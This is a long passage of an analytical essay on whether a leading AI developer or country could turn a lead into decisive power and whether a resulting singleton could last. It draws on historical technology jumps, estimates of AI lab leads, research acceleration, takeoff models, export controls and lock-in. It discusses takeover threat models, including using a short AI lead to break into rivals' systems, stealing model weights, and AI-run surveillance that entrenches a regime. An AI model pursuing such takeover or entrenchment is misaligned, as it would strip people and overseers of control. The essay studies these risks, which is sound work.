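The American nuclear monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that closely followed an American design. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had supplied details of the design. The bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the most important fact, that such a weapon would work. As late as July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union was most likely to have a bomb in mid-1953. If the United States had planned to act before its lead ran out, it would have expected to have about four more years, but it had less than two months.

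### Measuring sudden jumps

These three cases are famous because they changed so much, which means they can't show how often technology jumps ahead. To study this more systematically, the research group AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of possible jumps and looked for historical data on them. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the size of ships to the price of books.

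The researchers measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year, then goes from 600 to 800 five years after the last record. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so it has arrived 95 years early. The researchers call a jump large if it amounts to at least 100 years, and robust if it is clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the earlier trend.

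The researchers found 63 events that caused jumps of ten years or more, and ten of these events caused jumps that were both large and robust. The ten were

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt;
- the steamship *Great Eastern*;
- the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866;
- the Paris Gun, which Germany used in the First World War;
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919;
- the George Washington Bridge in New York;
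- nuclear weapons;
- intercontinental missiles;
- a superconductor discovered in 1987.

About a third of the trends contained a large, robust jump. That share is best treated as an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain a jump.

Only nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles clearly changed the balance of power. The telegraph may have helped Britain govern its colonies, but the steamship *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. Intercontinental missiles cut a weapon's travel time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. The Soviet Union tested one successfully in August 1957, when the United States was already testing its own. Neither country gained a lasting lead, and both became more vulnerable.

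A jump in technology is a poor guide to how much power will change hands. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons brought a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, yet they didn't make one country dominant. Britain's rise isn't on AI Impacts' list of jumps, perhaps because it came from faster growth across many industries. Columbus's second voyage, which opened the way for Cortés's conquest of Mexico, is listed as a jump of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, but it isn't among the ten cases rated as robust.

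Grace's explanation for some jumps could also apply to AI. Aircraft became faster year by year, but this did not speed up Atlantic crossings until a plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. The record speed for a crossing then roughly quadrupled, because years of gradual progress took effect at once. Similarly, an AI system might improve steadily but become dangerous suddenly, if a takeover required a minimum level of several abilities. Grace also noticed that 15 of the trends had sharp changes in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. She considers this a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that a jump may be the start of a period of faster progress.

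### What an AI lead would have in common with these cases

| Case | Size of the lead | How long it lasted | What it became | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iberian conquests | Better ships and weapons and more experience, but very few people | About 300 years in Spanish America, just over a century for Portugal in the Indian Ocean | Two conquered empires and a chain of ports | Strong rivals in Europe and Asia |
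| Industrial Britain | Ahead in most industries, with at most about 9% of world output | About a century | The strongest navy and the largest empire | Copying, and the growth of larger countries |
| US nuclear monopoly | The only country with the bomb, but fewer than 200 of them | Four years | Protection for allies | Few bombs, no wish for conquest, and Soviet spying |

AI could spread through trade, as British machinery did, and through spying, as the bomb did. A stolen AI model might help a rival much sooner than stolen bomb designs helped the Soviet Union, which still had to mine uranium and build reactors. Anyone with enough computer chips could run the stolen model almost at once. A foreign mill owner who bought a British loom could take it apart, while a foreign customer of an AI company sees only the system's answers and can lose access at any time. Davidson points out, however, that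 rivals can train their own models on those answers.

AI could also help whoever leads in it to extend that lead, which these earlier technologies did slowly or not at all. An atomic bomb doesn't help anyone design a better bomb. Steam engines helped make more steam engines, by pumping out coal mines and powering workshops, but people still had to invent each improvement. If AI does the research itself, a four-year lead could be worth much more than the four-year lead the United States had in atomic weapons.

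A shortage of people to govern conquered territory might also matter less, because the AI soldiers and officials that could make a coup possible could hold that territory. Cortés needed allies to fight for him, and the United States had too few soldiers to occupy the Soviet Union. A leader without such AI systems would still have to recruit local allies, who might remember that the Tlaxcalans helped Cortés and then came under Spanish rule.

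AI might be easier to use for deception than the atomic bomb was. After Hiroshima, every government knew what the United States had. A government or company could keep an advanced AI secret as long as it didn't sell access. Its rivals might then misjudge the danger as badly as Atahualpa did. But secrecy would make it harder to win by threats alone, as Russell hoped to, because a threat works only if the other side believes it.

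Today's states are also better equipped to resist. They have centuries of experience with invasion and foreign intrigue, they can warn one another within minutes, and nine of them have nuclear weapons. Neither the conquistadors nor industrial Britain faced an enemy that could destroy their cities within hours. The United States could act without that risk only until soon after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

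## Whether the leader in AI could get far enough ahead

Whether a lead in AI becomes decisive depends on how long the lead is and how fast takeoff would be. By late 2026 there was direct evidence on both, but AI companies keep the most useful part of it secret.

### How far apart the developers are

Judging by their publicly released models, the top three AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are all American and only weeks apart. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when it came out on 9 November 2026, and Epoch reported eight days later that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester with its own index, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's Gemini 4 Neon took third place when it came out on 18 November.

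Which AI model ranks first depends on the test. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model led Epoch's index by two points but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three on software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. A company could therefore top a general ranking without having the AI that helps most with AI research.

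The gap between the United States and China is longer. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares these open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's service. For each open-weight model, it gives the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

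A lag measured this way grows every day until the next release. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days have passed since then. Averages are steadier, and Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. By its figures, that length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. But their developers learn partly from closed models, and they can't overtake those models by copying them.

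### Why the true gaps may be larger

Developers can tune a model to do well on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. If the same is true of the newest models, the gap between the United States and China could be about twice as long as the public scores suggest.

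Companies also use new models internally before releasing them. If one company does this for six months and another for one month, and they release equally good models on the same day, the first is really five months ahead. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. Since this is true of followers as well as the leader, the public gap could be larger or smaller than the real one.

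Even a released model may not give outsiders everything its developer has. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available only to organisations that Anthropic approves.

Anthropic also protects what it knows about its own progress. In 2026 it gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, unusual access to its internal data but kept the right to redact what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Kokotajlo assumes this kind of secrecy when he argues that a project could get ahead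 by hoarding discoveries.

### AI research is already speeding up

METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Its staff examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

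The estimate is sensitive to how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. It is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

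Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed a warning threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic had written only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

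Test scores may exaggerate how close AI is to replacing researchers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If people still have to choose the projects and check the results, their time will limit how much AI can speed up research.

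An earlier acceleration spread to rivals quickly. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around when companies began developing reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, was 130 days behind the closed models when it came out, by Raschka's measure. An acceleration from AI doing the research could be harder to match, because a rival would need AI good enough to do the same work.

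### How fast a takeoff could be

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model what would happen if AI took over all the work of improving AI software while the supply of chips stayed fixed. The result depends on three quantities:

- how much faster software improves when AI first takes over the research;
- how much further software can improve before it reaches its limits;
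- *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

If *r* is above 1, progress keeps accelerating until software nears its limits. Suppose doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the one before. With an *r* of 0.8, each takes about 19 percent more, so progress slows. Davidson's central guess is about 1.2, but he thinks *r* could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6.

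At 1.2, software has to become about 64 times as efficient before the pace of progress doubles, which is a gentler acceleration than "explosion" suggests. So the jump in speed when AI first takes over would matter a great deal.

Davidson and Houlden give a roughly 60 percent chance that the process would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. These estimates come from a model that combines personal judgements about uncertain quantities.

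*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, describes a faster takeoff, in which AI goes from matching the best human programmers to superintelligence in under a year. In December 2026 the group estimated, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, that Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay could still matter in a race, because six weeks is about two thirds of the 64 days between the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

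### Whether computing power would slow it down

The main argument against a fast takeoff is that AI research requires experiments as well as ideas. Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and a million AI researchers would have to share the same chips. Suppose experiments take up half the time in a research project and thinking and programming take up the rest. If AI did the thinking and programming instantly, the project would be only twice as fast. Without faster experiments, the project could be ten times as fast only if experiments took up no more than a tenth of the time to begin with.

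AI researchers could also make better use of the chips. They might choose more promising experiments, stop failed ones early, catch bugs before a run begins and learn more from small models. These savings would help less if the important discoveries showed up only in the largest models, each of which takes months to train.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied companies' spending on researchers and computing power, and got different answers from two versions of their model. In the first, researchers could easily replace computing power, which would allow an intelligence explosion. In the second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra researchers were of little use without more computing power. The data covered only a few companies over about a decade, too little to decide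 between the two.

METR's findings are weak evidence for a fast takeoff, because Anthropic's research sped up more than its computing power can explain. But the findings cover only a doubling of the pace, which even a project that spends half its time on experiments could achieve. A speed-up of five or ten times would be a much better test.

### What a three-month lead would be worth

Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival when the leader's AI becomes good enough to make its research ten times faster. The table shows how the value of the lead depends on when the rival gets the same speed-up.

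| When the rival speeds up | Leader's advantage at that moment, in progress at the old pace | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's level at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time | 3 months | 9 days |
| One month later | 12 months | about 5 weeks |
| Three months later, by its own efforts | 30 months | 3 months |

If the rival reaches the same point by its own efforts, it is still three months behind on the calendar, but two and a half years' worth of progress now happens in those three months. About that much time passed between the releases of GPT-4o, in May 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2. A gap that large might let the leader break into its rival's computer systems or design weapons the rival couldn't counter.

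Once progress slowed to its old pace, the rival would close most of the gap within about three months, so the leader would have to gain control before then. That would be much easier with a cyberattack than with an army of robots, which the leader would still have to build.

Davidson and Houlden give about a 20 percent chance to an outcome that would match a tenfold speed-up sustained for a year. A three-month lead would equal nine months of progress with a threefold speed-up, or six months at the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic. A two-week lead, closer to the public gap between the top American companies, would equal less than five months of progress even with a tenfold speed-up.

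On the public evidence, one American company is unlikely to get decisively ahead of the others unless its lead is much longer than is publicly known. The United States has a better chance of getting decisively ahead of China, but it would need a fast takeoff and would meanwhile have to stop China from copying its progress.

### How AI spreads

Besides learning from a leader's products and publications, rivals can hire its employees, who take their knowledge with them. Rivals can also train their own models on a closed model's answers, which transfers some of its skills without revealing how its developer produced them. A company that stopped releasing its best AI would block this, one of the main ways of copying a model. But it would also give up the income from that AI, an objection Christiano raised to Kokotajlo.

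Theft could erase a lead at once. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. In the example above, a rival that stole the leader's newest model would have equally good AI, and with enough chips it could do research just as fast. To avoid falling behind again, it would have to use the stolen model to keep up or steal the next one too.

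Some advantages are harder to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A company that runs its own service can see which answers people accept and which they correct, while the developer of a model that people download and run themselves usually can't. This would favour companies with many customers and would give a leader a reason to sell its AI instead of hiding it.

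AI could also help protect a lead. In Forethought's analysis, Davidson asks whether American companies could tell their AI systems not to help foreign firms copy new technology. A German manufacturer might then use American AI to run its factory without learning how to build the next one. He leaves the question open. The manufacturer might buy AI from a company that didn't impose such limits.

### Export controls

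The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. These controls have not kept Chinese models far behind on public tests. But chips also determine how much work a country's AI can do. If two countries have equally good AI and one has five times as many chips, it can run about five times as many copies. In a takeoff driven by AIs doing research, having more chips could matter more than a three-month lead on public tests.

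Smuggling weakens the controls. In October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, was suspected of steering chips from the American company Nvidia to China. According to the timeline *AI and spies* (2026), Megaspeed is investigating whether it complied with the export rules, and Beijing accuses Washington of using spying claims as a pretext for a technological "blockade". Even a proven case would matter little unless the number of chips was large compared with what China could make or buy legally.

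In October 2026 China proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Foreign companies could therefore still learn from most of what Chinese developers publish. The American government has not blocked this either. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

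Export controls can also make a rival more self-sufficient. A Chinese company that can't buy American chips has more reason to buy Chinese ones, and its orders help pay for better designs. Controls are therefore most useful to a leader if takeoff comes before the rival has built its own supply.

### Countries that adopt AI late

A country can have access to the best AI without using it widely. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries. They found that new technologies reach poor countries sooner than they used to, but that the gap in how intensively countries use them has widened.

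Automation would probably spread in a similar way, because it saves more money where wages are high. If a machine costs ten times as much relative to wages in one country as in another, and the cost of machines halves every three years, the first country will start using the machine about ten years after the second. A shortage of capital or reliable electricity could make the delay longer.

In a fast-growing world, a delay like this creates a large income gap. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) modelled a fully automated economy that eventually grows by about 18 percent a year. A country following the same path ten years later would have about a fifth of the leader's output. At 3 percent growth, it would have about three quarters.

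Slow adoption of AI could keep most countries from competing for world power, but probably not the leader's main rival. China already has many factories and robots, so it could put AI to work in industry much sooner than a poor country could. The result might be two dominant powers, with all other countries far behind.

### Whether AI concentrates or disperses power

In 2025 the research organisation RAND published *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, which describes eight scenarios for AGI. In some, AGI strengthens the United States. In others, it strengthens the country's adversaries or changes the international order in a different way, or AGI development stops. RAND concludes that much depends on how centralised development is. One country could gain a large advantage if a few actors control development, while power could spread to smaller states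 and non-state groups if many can build AGI. RAND doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is.

In 2026, the best AI models require so much computing power that only a few companies can pay for it, which tends to centralise power. But anyone can download a model that is a few months behind, which tends to disperse power. Such a model may be almost as good as the best if takeoff is slow. In a fast takeoff it could be hopelessly outdated, and most organisations would not have enough chips to catch up.

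If the American government merged the leading AI companies into a single project, that project could combine their chips and discoveries and increase the country's lead over China. The merger would also end the competition through which these companies now spread their technology. But foreign spies would have only one target, and China would have a clearer reason to threaten the project.

### Evidence that would change the odds

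The most useful figure would be the pace of research at each leading company, measured in the same way. If METR found that OpenAI and Google had also doubled their pace, that would suggest that the acceleration was shared and that a single winner was less likely. If one company sped up much more than its rivals, that would be a warning sign, particularly if it kept its best models to itself. Outsiders would also need to know how long each company uses a model before releasing it.

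Researchers could judge the speed of takeoff by checking whether a company's progress keeps accelerating while its computing power stays the same. If each doubling of AI research on the same chips produced fewer improvements, a decisive lead would become less likely. If a company's pace rose from twice to five times the old rate without a matching increase in chips, that would be strong evidence that a decisive lead was more likely.

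The time rivals take to copy a major advance also matters, and DeepSeek's 130 days is a rough baseline. If rivals began to need more than a year, or if the gap on private tests kept growing, secrecy and export controls would be working better than they have so far. A successful theft of a leading model would suggest they were working less well.

None of these figures would show how soon better AI could produce military or industrial power. The best measure of that would be how long robots and factories take to double their own number. If this doubling time fell from years to months while one country was still well ahead in AI, that country could turn its lead into military or industrial power before others caught up.

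## Whether a singleton would last and keep competition from returning

Whoever gained control of the world would then have to keep it. If a singleton broke up after a few centuries, top-level competition would start again, and so would the competitive selection that Bostrom wants a singleton to stop.

A singleton would have to last an extraordinarily long time. The Earth can probably support life for about another billion years, and Assadi's imagined million-year government would cover only about a tenth of one percent of that. Even a million years is far longer than any government in history has lasted. The median large polity in Taagepera's data stayed above half its peak size for 130 years, which is roughly what a constant 0.5 percent annual risk of falling below that level would produce. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, a singleton would need an annual risk of collapse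 of about one in ten million, roughly 50,000 times lower than the risk for those polities.

A shorter-lived singleton could still matter a great deal. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so colonists travelling at a fifth of the speed of light might settle most of it within a million years. If a singleton chose those colonists and their laws, its decisions could outlast it. But the singleton's break-up would be hard to undo. Assadi points out that competition can change what competitors value, so a second singleton might pursue aims that almost nobody held before the first one fell.

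### Why past tyrannies ended

Twentieth-century totalitarian governments tried harder than most to eliminate every rival within their borders. In *The totalitarian threat*, a 2008 book chapter, the economist Bryan Caplan writes that these governments killed over 100 million civilians but needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. The rest served mainly to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the state. A singleton that only wanted to keep its position could therefore be much milder, and might provoke less resistance.

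None of the main totalitarian regimes stayed totalitarian for long. In extracts on Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that Hitler's Reich lasted less than thirteen years, and that the Soviet Union and China became far less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. He asks whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or whether this was a lucky accident. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and no foreign army could do that to a singleton. In the Soviet Union and China, the change depended on who succeeded Stalin and Mao.

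Caplan argues on Econlib that revolutions select for "bloodthirsty risk-taking true believers", so a country's prospects stay bleak until the founding generation dies. Later leaders may believe less strongly. A regime could try to keep them loyal by shielding them from foreign ideas, but then they would know too little about rival countries, and their own country might fall dangerously far behind. A world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals to keep up with, and its officials would have no freer society to compare with their own.

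Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand, according to Econlib (2008). In his chapter, the chance falls to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25 percent if it drops to one. He admits that these figures involve a lot of guesswork. They show how much he expects outside rivals to limit tyranny, but they don't measure how long a democratic or machine singleton would last.

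A leader's death creates an opening for change but doesn't guarantee it. The Soviet and Chinese reforms may have owed a lot to luck. Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, accepts that both successions produced more reform-minded leaders, but disputes the usual account of how those leaders won, attributing the victories of Nikita Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping to prestige, manipulation and coercion. If he is right, a hardliner with better connections might have won instead. North Korea has handed power from father to son twice since 1948 and remains extremely repressive, even with a rich democracy next door.

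### How AI could preserve a regime

Advanced technology might remove the problem of succession. Assadi points out that a human ruler might stay in office indefinitely if medicine could stop ageing. An AI ruler might do the same without medicine, since it wouldn't age.

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could make institutions so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate intelligent action could disrupt them. Lock-in means that a set of institutions or values becomes stable for a very long time. There was little detailed work on the idea before this paper. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had used it to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, he called his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy"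 and said that no in-depth technical report supported it, only some informal notes by Riedel.

Preserving a record is the easiest part. Suppose a description of a regime's values is a trillion bits long, and each stored bit has a one in a million chance of changing by accident in a year. A single copy would pick up about a million errors a year. If the regime kept five copies, compared them every year and restored each bit to the majority value, an error would survive only if at least three copies of the same bit changed in the same year. That would happen about once in 100,000 years. With nine copies, it would happen about once in eight quadrillion years, which is more than half a million times the age of the universe.

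This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A fire could destroy all of them if they were in one building, so the regime would have to spread them widely. A saboteur with permission to edit every copy would be a greater danger, and extra copies wouldn't protect against that.

People can also preserve a text perfectly and still disagree about what it means. Judges argue over constitutions because the words don't settle every new case. AGI could preserve the interpreter along with the text. A regime that had an AI with the goals its founders wanted could store it, run a fresh copy centuries later, and ask it what to do about a situation the founders never imagined. But if the original AI had the wrong goals, the same methods would preserve those too.

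A regime also has to enforce its decisions. Bostrom thinks mind control and surveillance are among the technologies that might make a singleton perpetually stable. Surveillance has always needed many people. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informants to watch 16 million people, and the government still fell. AI could watch everyone without relying on human watchers who might change sides.

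Reliable lie detection would make conspiracy harder still, because a ruler could regularly ask every official about plots. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, discusses surveillance and lie detection as ways to keep such a regime in power, though it considers perpetual rule less likely.

These mechanisms make extreme stability look technically possible, but that doesn't show that anyone would build all of them and get them right the first time. The exception for "intelligent action" is also large, because it covers actions by the regime's own officials, who have access to its systems.

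### Rivals inside the government

A singleton without outside competitors would still have to prevent challenges from within. Bostrom says it would need to regulate itself so that no internal development could eventually overturn its constitution. The taxes and subsidies he proposes would be part of this regulation, perhaps along with a ban on the most dangerous kinds of agent.

Some of the dangerous agents might work for the government. Turchin and Gavrilets quote a summary of evolutionary theory by the biologists D. S. Wilson and E. O. Wilson: "Selfishness beats altruism within groups. Altruistic groups beat selfish groups." An official who spends public money to build a following may rise faster than an honest colleague. When states compete, those with too many such officials tend to lose, which limits how far the practice can spread. A world government would remove that limit because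 there would be no better-run state to defeat it, while selfish officials could still get ahead of honest ones.

Over long periods, even a slight advantage would be enough for a faction to spread. Suppose 1 percent of officials put their own faction first, and in each round of promotions they place 5 percent more successors than their colleagues do. They would make up half of all officials after about 94 rounds, or 470 years if each round took five years. With an advantage of only 0.1 percent, it would take about 23,000 years. A government could hire inspectors to find and remove these officials, but the inspectors might form a faction too.

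Such factions would be harder to contain without an outside enemy. Turchin and Gavrilets expect a world state to split because it would lack one. One of their examples is the great nomadic confederations of Central Asia, whose unity depended on neighbouring farming empires.

Provinces can also outlast the states that rule them. Turchin and Gavrilets describe how the Romans divided Gaul into about 300 districts that followed the territories of existing tribes. These districts became counties under the Carolingians and bailiwicks under later French kings. Auvergne is still named after a pre-Roman tribal confederation. A world government that ruled through today's countries would likewise preserve its potential successors, with their own capitals, officials and loyalties.

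An AI singleton would be less vulnerable to much of this. If its officials were copies of one system with the same goals, they would have no factions to promote and would need no enemy to keep them loyal. This would last only while the copies stayed alike, and copies that did different jobs for centuries would learn different things.

### What bodies do about competing cells

Bodies show how closely a large group can come to ending competition among its members. The tens of trillions of cells in a human body mostly cooperate. Tomasik notes that states contain much more conflict. Companies, politicians and people seeking status compete inside a state, and their conflicts shape its policies, while cells carry out instructions in their shared DNA. He adds that neurons may be an exception, since they may compete to form connections.

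Cells cooperate partly because nearly all of them descend from one fertilised egg and carry almost the same genes. Most can pass those genes on only by helping the body to reproduce. A skin cell that multiplies at the body's expense usually gains nothing lasting, because its descendants die with the body. Bodies also have ways to stop such cells. Many damaged cells self-destruct, and the immune system kills some of those that don't.

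Even so, about one person in five develops cancer, in which a line of cells escapes these controls and spreads at the expense of other cells. Occasionally such a line outlives the body it came from. One contagious tumour, whose cells all descend from a single animal, has passed from dog to dog for thousands of years.

A singleton made of AI copies would resemble a body more than a state. It could regularly replace its officials with fresh copies of a saved original, which would discard any harmful changes, much as each new body starts from a single fertilised egg. However, identical copies would share weaknesses, so an argument or a piece of malicious code that corrupted one might corrupt them all.

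Animals also evolved their defences against cancer through an enormous number of deaths, as those with better defences survived and had offspring. A singleton couldn't learn from the collapse of other singletons, so it would have to rely on simulations and on failures small enough to survive. The last merger has no biological precedent either, because, as Assadi observes, no organism has ever included all of life, except perhaps at the very beginning.

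### Decay and changing values

Hanson's main objection would apply even if every official were loyal. He argues in *Will Design Escape Selection?* that the complex structures people build to override competition consistently "rot". He thinks a world government strong enough to manage competition would slowly decay and eventually drag civilisation down with it.

Software can decay without anyone meaning harm. Programmers add features and fix particular problems until the parts depend on one another in ways nobody fully understands. Each change then breaks something else, and starting again takes less work than making another repair. In a market, a new company with a new program can displace the old one. With no competitors, a singleton would have to replace its own failing parts, and the part that made those decisions might be failing too.

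Restoring a saved copy wouldn't fully solve this, since an old design may no longer suit a changed world. A singleton might do better to let many internal organisations compete and replace those that decayed. That would keep most of its structure from decaying, but the authority that set the rules would still have no competitor. Hanson would prefer competition to continue among units that can coordinate without letting their methods of coordination decay, though he leaves open how they would do it.

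His evidence comes from human organisations and the things they build. A superintelligent AI that could redesign its institutions from scratch every few years might avoid the problem, but nobody has experience of such a system. The objection is therefore stronger against a world government run by people than against a machine singleton.

A singleton could also survive but stop doing what its founders wanted. Tomasik expects that agents in the year 2500 will have very different values from people today, partly because values change unpredictably even with little evolutionary pressure. A singleton whose values drifted this way might stay dominant but no longer protect conscious or enjoyable lives. Some people would call the change moral progress, and others would be horrified.

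Bostrom suggests a precaution he calls a "safety pact". Before an uploaded mind altered itself, it would appoint an unaltered copy as overseer, with the power to reverse the alteration if the results were bad. The overseer might catch obvious mistakes. But if the alteration made the mind much more intelligent, the overseer would have to judge reasoning it couldn't follow. It might also reverse an improvement in the mind's values because it didn't yet understand the reasons for it.

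Bostrom thinks a singleton could be safe without forbidding novelty, because it could allow experiments and step in if one turned out badly. That works as long as it recognises the danger in time. To be more certain of safety, it would have to restrict change more heavily, which would bring the stagnation that Hanson fears.

### Distance between the stars

A government confined to the Earth can send an order anywhere in its territory in a fraction of a second. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light-years away, so a government on Earth would wait more than eight years for an answer from a colony there. If a colony 50 light-years away rebelled, the government would hear of it 50 years later. A fleet travelling at half the speed of light would then need a century to arrive. Even if the rebels' economy grew by only 3 percent a year, it would be more than eighty times as large when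 the fleet arrived as when the rebellion began.

A singleton couldn't govern such colonies from home. It would have to send its laws and the means of enforcing them along with the colonists, so that every colony would act against rebels without waiting for instructions. Bostrom considers this essentially a technical problem. He proposes making colonists and their descendants want to obey the basic laws. As technology improved, the colonists would have to check more and more thoroughly that their descendants shared this desire, so that the probability of defection approached zero.

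The chance that a new colony turns disloyal would have to approach zero quickly as the singleton expands. Suppose the first colony has a one in a thousand chance of turning disloyal, and every colony founds two more. If the chance halved with each generation, the doubling number of new colonies would cancel out the decline, and the singleton could expect about one new rebel colony every thousand generations. If the chance fell to a quarter with each generation, the total expected number of rebel colonies would never exceed 0.002, however long expansion continued. These figures count only failures when colonies are new, and colonies might also change after thousands of years on their own.

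One rebellion would not necessarily end the singleton. Loyal neighbours might contain a rebel colony they surrounded, but one at the frontier could keep moving outwards and claiming new territory. A singleton could avoid this problem by never settling other stars, but it would give up most of the resources within reach.

Staying at home wouldn't protect a singleton from other civilisations, and top-level competition would resume if independent aliens came within reach. Competitive pressure might return long before then. A singleton that expected to meet aliens in a hundred million years would have a reason to claim as much space as possible first, so it could no longer give up a percentage point of growth for leisure and music without worrying about the consequences. It could enjoy its wealth later, as Christiano suggests patient agents would, but it would be under competitive pressure in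 the meantime.

### What an end to competition would bring

If a singleton did last, its benefits could be very large. It could prevent arms races, a wasteful race for space, and extreme inequality. Bostrom worries that one state, group or individual might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take an enormous share of the world's resources. The winner might then form its own singleton. A singleton already formed by agreement could distribute the gains more fairly.

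Creating a singleton could be dangerous, particularly if a country tried to do it by force while others could still resist. Bostrom adds that trying to prevent one could also be dangerous in some situations. Some kinds of singleton would need extra layers of bureaucracy, whose burden might outweigh the gains from coordination.

The greatest danger is that the singleton itself would be bad. States can also turn bad, but as Bostrom puts it, "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad." A bad singleton would lack the correctives that rivals provide, including the technology and scientific ideas that a badly run country can now import from better-run societies. It could get new ideas only from people under its own control.

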